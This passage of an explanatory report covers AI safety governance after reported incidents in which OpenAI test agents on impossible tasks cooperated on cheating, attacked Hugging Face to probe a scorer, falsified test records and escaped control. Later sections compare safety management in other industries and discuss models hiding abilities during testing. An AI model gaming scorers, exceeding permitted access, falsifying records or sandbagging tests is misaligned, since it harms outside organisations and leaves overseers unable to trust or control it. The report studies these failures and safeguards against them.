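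They want lawmakers to require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. Agencies could refine these rules, investigate serious events and collect regular reports on models that companies use only internally. METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation.

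State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. As of early December, neither OpenAI's August request for a stronger law nor Governor Newsom's September order appears to have changed the law's reporting rules. The legislature's regular session ended in August, and the next one begins on 7 December.

### METR's investigation

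OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. Their findings appear in the 91-page report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of individual agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this left gaps, and the company invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 records, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the records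 were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the unapproved message channel and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were meant to work separately, but many had received impossible tasks, and they began to cooperate on a general method of cheating. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had first explained the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

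Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though some refused. Agents deliberately falsified entries in more than 7 per cent of the records, always in small tests that were easy to spot. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

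The investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The investigators could not assess the safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. They therefore did not examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June, though that decision fell within the dates.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for evidence. They could request data but not search the company's systems, and they could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught several errors by these agents and expect that others remain.

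OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say they marked every redaction important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that while editing they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider this.

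### How the American accident investigator differs

A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's terms and asked for "NTSB-level access" in future. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

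| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the investigation | The company's invitation | Federal law |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about a period OpenAI chose | Whatever the board considers relevant to the cause |
| Evidence | Data and interviews the company agreed to provide | Power to enter sites, inspect records and issue subpoenas |
| Publication | The company could redact non-public information | The board decides, within legal limits on trade secrets |
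| Usual length | Six days on site | One to two years |
| Funding | Unpaid, with free computing credits from the company | Congress |
| Power to order changes | None | None, but the Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days |

The NTSB also needs help from the companies it investigates, because they know their own machines best. Manufacturers and airlines can join the fact-finding as parties, but they must follow the board's rules and do not write the conclusions. In June 2024, after a Boeing executive discussed an unfinished investigation with journalists, the board cut off the company's access to the information it was gathering. OpenAI, by contrast, controlled the investigators' access.

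The NTSB investigates causes and leaves punishment to others. American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which helps companies be candid, although litigants can still bring the same facts to court by other means. OpenAI's report has no such protection, and its account of missed warnings could help California, which sued the company less than three months after the report came out.

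An AI version of the NTSB would need a way to choose cases, since an agent's misbehaviour is harder to recognise than a crash. Its investigators would also need to be able to preserve records before a company or its agents altered them. But Congress could give a small team the right to enter premises, copy records and publish findings without first settling how to regulate AI, because the team would not need to decide which models are safe enough to release.

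### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither law requires the state to prove that the break-in was a critical safety incident under SB 53.

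The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its controls and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested these models in a flawed environment and "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped.

According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging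 Face hack* (2026). The public does not know how serious the others were, and some may have been as minor as an agent opening a forbidden web page.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. A spokesperson pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its warnings to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The company objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, but said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. In the statement Smalley quotes, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80. Whether the safeguards were adequate was outside the independent report's scope.

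No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's account supports the claim that staff missed signs of escape, but does not show that anyone knowingly ignored them. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July, followed by an investigation that led to Hugging Face.

Whether the attack was foreseeable is harder to judge. OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and the agents used previously unknown software flaws. But OpenAI also reports that in May agents had used other people's exposed credentials to enter Hugging Face accounts, in what it considers unrelated work. The state's case is much stronger if staff knew this before July, but OpenAI has not made clear when they found out.

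California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business practices, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also seeks repayment of money people lost and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000 in total. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every affected user. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the money.

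### OpenAI's corrective actions

In August OpenAI announced changes to its security, monitoring, training and incident response. Its Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee have reviewed this work. The table lists the main changes, their status at the time and who could check them.

| Corrective action | Status in August 2026 | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate risky tests from the internet and from other internal systems | Partly in place | Security testers with access to OpenAI's systems |
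| Monitor reasoning in tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required | An auditor who compares records of all runs with the monitor's logs |
| Pause activity after the most severe alerts unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | In place | An auditor with the alert logs, or an observer at a drill |
| Build tools to find and stop any test across the company | In development | An observer at a drill |
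| Define which warnings staff must escalate, and who may stop a test or approve its restart | In development | Anyone, if OpenAI publishes the rules |
| Train models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken | Under way | Anyone who can give a released model an impossible task |

Outsiders can confirm some of OpenAI's immediate actions. Hugging Face knows when OpenAI contacted it, and the maker of the faulty software knows which flaws OpenAI reported. Researchers can also give OpenAI's released models impossible tasks and count how often they cheat. Good results would be only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's commercial products have instructions and controls that its internal tests lacked. OpenAI estimates that these can make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times less likely.

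The changes to incident response matter most, since staff had seen the warnings but lacked clear rules on what to do about them. These changes are also the hardest for the public to assess, because OpenAI has not named the people who can stop a test or published the severity levels that would oblige them to. The outside assessors who signed agreements with the company in November may see more, depending on the terms of their access. Reviewing a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed could show whether any others, like the one on 27 June, should have stopped a test.

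## Whether safety management systems reduce accidents and whether they suit AI

Many of OpenAI's corrective actions after the Hugging Face break-in, such as rules for escalating warnings, are routine in industries that have handled dangerous technology for decades. Whether they will prevent another break-in depends on how well they work in those industries and on whether AI differs in ways that make them ineffective.

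### Experiments with workplace inspections

The best experimental evidence concerns government inspections, which are only one part of safety management. California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some employers in high-injury industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals (converted from logarithms to percentages) of about 2 to 16 per cent for injury rates and 8 to 40 per cent for costs.

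The agency picked employers at random, but the researchers did not know which employers had been in the draw, so they used uninspected firms in the same industry and region as the comparison group. Some of those firms may have been picked but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate" in its review of the study, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

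A federal programme removed this problem by holding a recorded lottery among workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The same researchers later followed 13,251 of these workplaces. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that those selected for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time, so the foundation calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

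Inspectors never visited about a fifth of the selected workplaces and later visited 24 per cent of those that were not selected, so comparing the two groups understates the effect of inspections. A later paper on the programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. It calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most.

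These studies support the Gujarat trial's conclusion that outside checks can change what companies do when an authority can punish them. They do not test whether appointing an accountable executive or writing a hazard analysis makes a company safer. They count injuries to individual workers, such as falls and strains, which are far more common than explosions.

### What reviews of whole systems found

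Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, commissioned a review of whole safety management systems. For that review, *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, Thomas (2012) screened 2,009 articles and found 37 that measured effects on safety. Only five of those were about transport: three in aviation, two in shipping and none in rail.

Most of the 37 studies had weak designs. Seventeen compared organisations at the same time without assigning them to groups, so companies that adopted a system may already have been more careful than the others. Sixteen measured outcomes only once, usually with a survey. If a manager rates the safety system highly and reports few accidents, both answers may reflect the manager's optimism. The one randomised trial did not measure accidents or injuries.

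Of the 19 studies with objective data, 15 dealt with ordinary workplace safety, and most of those found benefits. Two found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems. But the studies differed on which components mattered. In one, they were accident investigation, audits, subcontractor management and safety incentives. In another, they were hazard identification, tracking of fixes and health promotion.

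Only four studies with objective data looked at industries where accidents are rare and catastrophic. In one, scores on a standard audit of the management system did not predict injuries or leaks of hazardous material. Another found no real relationship between everyday safety and catastrophic accidents. However, a study of offshore oil and gas linked management commitment to lower accident rates. Thomas concluded that safety management systems do appear to reduce accidents, perhaps because of the effort a company puts into the whole system more than any single component.

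A better study would be difficult because major accidents are rare. Suppose 500 chemical plants have a management system and 500 do not. A plant without one has a major accident once in 1,000 years on average, and the system halves that rate. After ten years, researchers would expect five accidents in one group and two or three in the other, a difference that could easily be luck. They would need about 90 years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. A study of frontier AI would have only a handful of companies to compare.

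The long-term fall in airline deaths does not establish whether safety management systems reduce accidents either. The American commercial aviation death rate fell by 95 per cent over the 20 years before 2018, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, but US airlines did not have to complete their safety management systems until 2018, so most of the improvement came before the requirement took full effect. Better aircraft, training and warning equipment also contributed. More recently, Australian investigators have found significant problems in how airlines use these systems, and the ATSB has begun a *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* to find out which problems are common.

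### Texas City and the wrong measure

The American process safety rule had been in force for more than a decade when an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. The CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, published its findings two years later.

Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. The control system showed about 8 feet of liquid when there were 158 feet, and a separate alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed through an outdated vent stack and turned to vapour, which exploded, probably ignited by an idling pickup truck. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of them as close as 121 feet to the base of the vent system.

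BP had the right written procedures. They required operators to drain liquid from the tower during start-up and managers to clear nonessential people from the area. But the CSB described a "check the box" mentality, in which staff signed off requirements they had not met. Flammable material had escaped from the stack eight times in earlier years, but neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, had investigated. Although audits had found deep-seated problems, managers at every level had responded inadequately and too late.

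Managers also had the reassurance of a very low personal injury rate, although 23 people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years. BP calculated the rate as recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, counting a death the same as any other injury. A refinery can lower this rate by preventing slips and falls even while its gauges and alarms deteriorate. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, could overlook the same problems because it concentrated on sites with high injury rates. It had made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* in Oil & Gas Journal.

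In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that BP and the rig's operator, Transocean, had again concentrated on worker injuries, and that a CSB investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City.

Texas City is a reason to be cautious about the inspection studies, because they measured the kind of injury that BP already had under control. An AI company could make a similar mistake by tracking the percentage of harmful requests its filters refuse. Most such requests are probably crude, so the figure could improve every quarter while nobody checked whether agents could escape from their test environment. The company would learn more about that danger by counting the alerts staff had not explained, or the days a known gap in the isolation had stayed open.

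### The 737 MAX and borrowed independence

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In both of its fatal crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees called authorized representatives, who checked for the agency whether designs met its rules. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one representative agreed in 2013 to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data but did not report them to the FAA.

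A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing was not legally required to disclose the test and did not do so.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, so its harsher judgements deserve some caution. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS even though it and Boeing had followed the established certification processes (AVweb, *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*). Following those processes had not given the FAA the facts it needed to judge the aircraft.

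Boeing did not have to run a safety management system at the time of the crashes, because the FAA extended that requirement to manufacturers only in 2024. The crashes are therefore evidence about reviewers' independence more than about management systems. Reviewers paid by the company need a duty to report their findings to someone outside it who has enough expertise to understand them. Safety staff at American AI companies are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives, since no regulator has appointed them to act on its behalf. California's law protects some of them if they report a danger to the state, but does not require them to report it.

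Rebuilding independent oversight after delegating it can take years. Congress tightened aircraft certification in December 2020, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. The Transportation Department's inspector general later called the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production lines "not effective", according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*.

### The case against transfer to AI

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting risk management from aviation and nuclear power to AI. A developer first states how much risk is tolerable, for instance no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then works out which test scores would indicate danger and how well safeguards must perform once a model reaches those scores, and stops development if the safeguards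 fall short.

Suppose experts expect 20 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, each with a 5 per cent chance of success without safeguards. On average, one attempt a year would then succeed. To keep the chance of any success at about 1 per cent a year, safeguards must stop 99 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If a better model doubles each attempt's chance of success, safeguards must stop 99.5 per cent.

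Critics doubt that a calculation like this can work for AI because the hazards are poorly known. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because thousands of pumps have failed. Campos and colleagues recommend step-by-step models of how harm could occur and open-ended testing, in which specialists look for dangers that nobody has listed. Such testing might reveal that a model can pick up dangerous knowledge from long documents a user gives it, even if it learned none in training.

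There is some evidence that older methods help. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Rismani and colleagues, who found that hazard analysis methods from aviation and medical devices uncover dangers in machine learning systems. Those methods needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

The probabilities are harder to estimate. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, who could judge, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. But if the experts in the earlier example expected 20 attempts and there were 200, safeguards that stopped 99 per cent of attacks would leave about a 10 per cent chance of success each year, ten times the limit. There have been too few catastrophes to reveal such an error. The framework is useful for making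 the assumptions visible, but it does not ensure that they are accurate.

**AI systems also change within months.** The proposed solution is to do most of the risk management work before the final training run. Developers can set limits, model the risks, choose thresholds and predict which safeguards they will need, leaving only the measurements and open-ended testing for later. This is sensible, but it works less well for abilities that nobody predicted or that appear only when a customer connects the model to a new tool. The developer then has to reopen the analysis after release, as chemical plant operators reopen theirs when they change a process.

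**A model may behave differently when tested**, unlike a hazardous chemical such as chlorine. Stelling and colleagues warn that an AI system might conceal a dangerous ability or get around restrictions on its use, which would undermine risk management. In Campos and colleagues' method, a high test score triggers stronger safeguards, so a model that deliberately scored low would never trigger them.

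Older industries have also dealt with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers can likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use. This method largely fails for dangers such as a model helping with a mass killing, because it relies on observing the behaviour in ordinary use, and developers cannot wait for that to happen.

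A developer might instead argue that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. This argument doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but it requires testers who can attack the safeguards at least as well as the model can.

**A careful company that stops can fall behind its competitors.** This pressure is not unique to AI. Boeing was rushing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and BP had ordered 25 per cent budget cuts at its refineries in both 1999 and 2005. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerable level of risk, so that no company can gain by accepting more. Aviation already does this, but it works only among companies subject to the same regulator.

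International competition is harder to control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One recounts how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it appeared to preserve American dominance. Another models a technology race and finds that investing in safety can increase overall danger by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner. This result is theoretical, but it means better safety management inside each company might not make the race as a whole safer.

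Finally, **some harms would be too severe to learn from afterwards**. Airlines became safer partly by investigating crashes, but Stelling and colleagues point out that a global catastrophe would end that kind of learning. Nuclear operators rely less on learning from accidents because they also study small failures and model how several could combine, but their record is mixed. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind formal compliance. The damage from Fukushima was limited enough that the industry could still learn from it and change.

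AI companies can learn from near misses before a disaster, but only about failures that resemble those they have already seen. A company that eliminated minor misbehaviour by its agents could still be unprepared for a model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious harm.

Hatz acknowledges that AI differs greatly from nuclear technology. AI has many civilian uses, is digital and hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. She argues that the comparison is still useful because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. Her argument supports studying nuclear history more than it supports copying nuclear rules.

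### Cost, small developers and incumbents

Other critics worry that AI companies will copy too much. Safety staff, outside tests and legal reviews cost money, and delays can cost more. The inspection studies are mildly reassuring, since neither the Californian nor the federal one detected harm to sales, employment or business survival. But a federal inspection cost the agency only about $3,400, while a full management system requires permanent staff.

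Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation can reduce a developer's costs. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if the whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer that can prove it follows a recognised standard may therefore be easier to defend in court and cheaper to insure. This is plausible, but much of the supporting evidence comes from interviews about nuclear operators. Detailed records can also help the plaintiff, which may happen to OpenAI in California.

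Safety programmes burden small companies more than large ones. A safety team that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10 per cent at one that earns $100 million. California's revenue threshold spares the smaller company from having to write a safety framework, but it can also exempt a dangerous model. The European threshold depends on the computing used to train the model, so a small company that trains a very powerful one has to comply. That threshold can also burden a start-up whose model is harmless.

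Rules can also protect established companies by discouraging new competitors. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, partly because designing an aircraft is so expensive, but also because certification favours a company with an approved design and an experienced legal team. According to the House report, the FAA had also come to serve the industry it was supposed to control, a problem known as regulatory capture. Large AI companies could gain similar influence if legislators relied on them to write the standards. The rules for frontier AI are too recent to show how much they have affected competition.

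Thomas warns that safety management systems tend to gain components and rarely lose any, which may leave less time for the critical ones. Managers are reluctant to abolish a safety procedure because they could be blamed if an accident followed. Nobody has shown which of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues use prevent harm. If an engineer spends a week describing a test environment for three different reports instead of repairing it, the company may become easier to audit but less safe.

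Legislators can limit this by letting one report satisfy several laws. Companies can drop documents that changed no decision in the past year and that no auditor or regulator needs.

### What transfers readily and what needs new science

Thomas argues that some safety practices, like using a parachute, need no randomised trial because it is obvious why they work. An organisation that never investigates its accidents is likely to repeat them, whether it makes chemicals or AI models. The same reasoning supports giving someone clear authority to stop a dangerous test, but not a long list of procedures whose effects nobody can explain.

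| Practice | What AI developers can copy now | What still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and escalation | Named owners and written authority to stop work | Little |
| Change control | Review before each change, records and a tested way back | Which small changes unlock dangerous abilities |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | Confidential channels, investigation and shared warnings | Whether minor misbehaviour predicts severe misbehaviour |
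| Independent audit | Random samples and repeated tests | How to verify claims about a model's goals |
| Hazard analysis | Step-by-step models of how failures lead to harm | How to find hazards that nobody has imagined |
| Limits on risk | A stated limit, set by a public authority where possible | Probability estimates reliable enough to enforce it |
| Safeguards | Attacks on filters, access controls and isolation | Protection against models that resist control |

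The practices that transfer most easily to AI concern people and records, which are much the same in any industry. The hardest to transfer depend on predicting how a model will behave in conditions testers cannot safely create. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' measures against loss of control were especially undeveloped, and that most frameworks described research directions where they should have specified safeguards.

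Some of that research can use an old method for testing inspectors. One team trains a model to hide a particular ability, and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Repeating this with many models would give developers a measured detection rate to use in their risk estimates, although a model that had learned to hide an ability on its own might be harder to catch.
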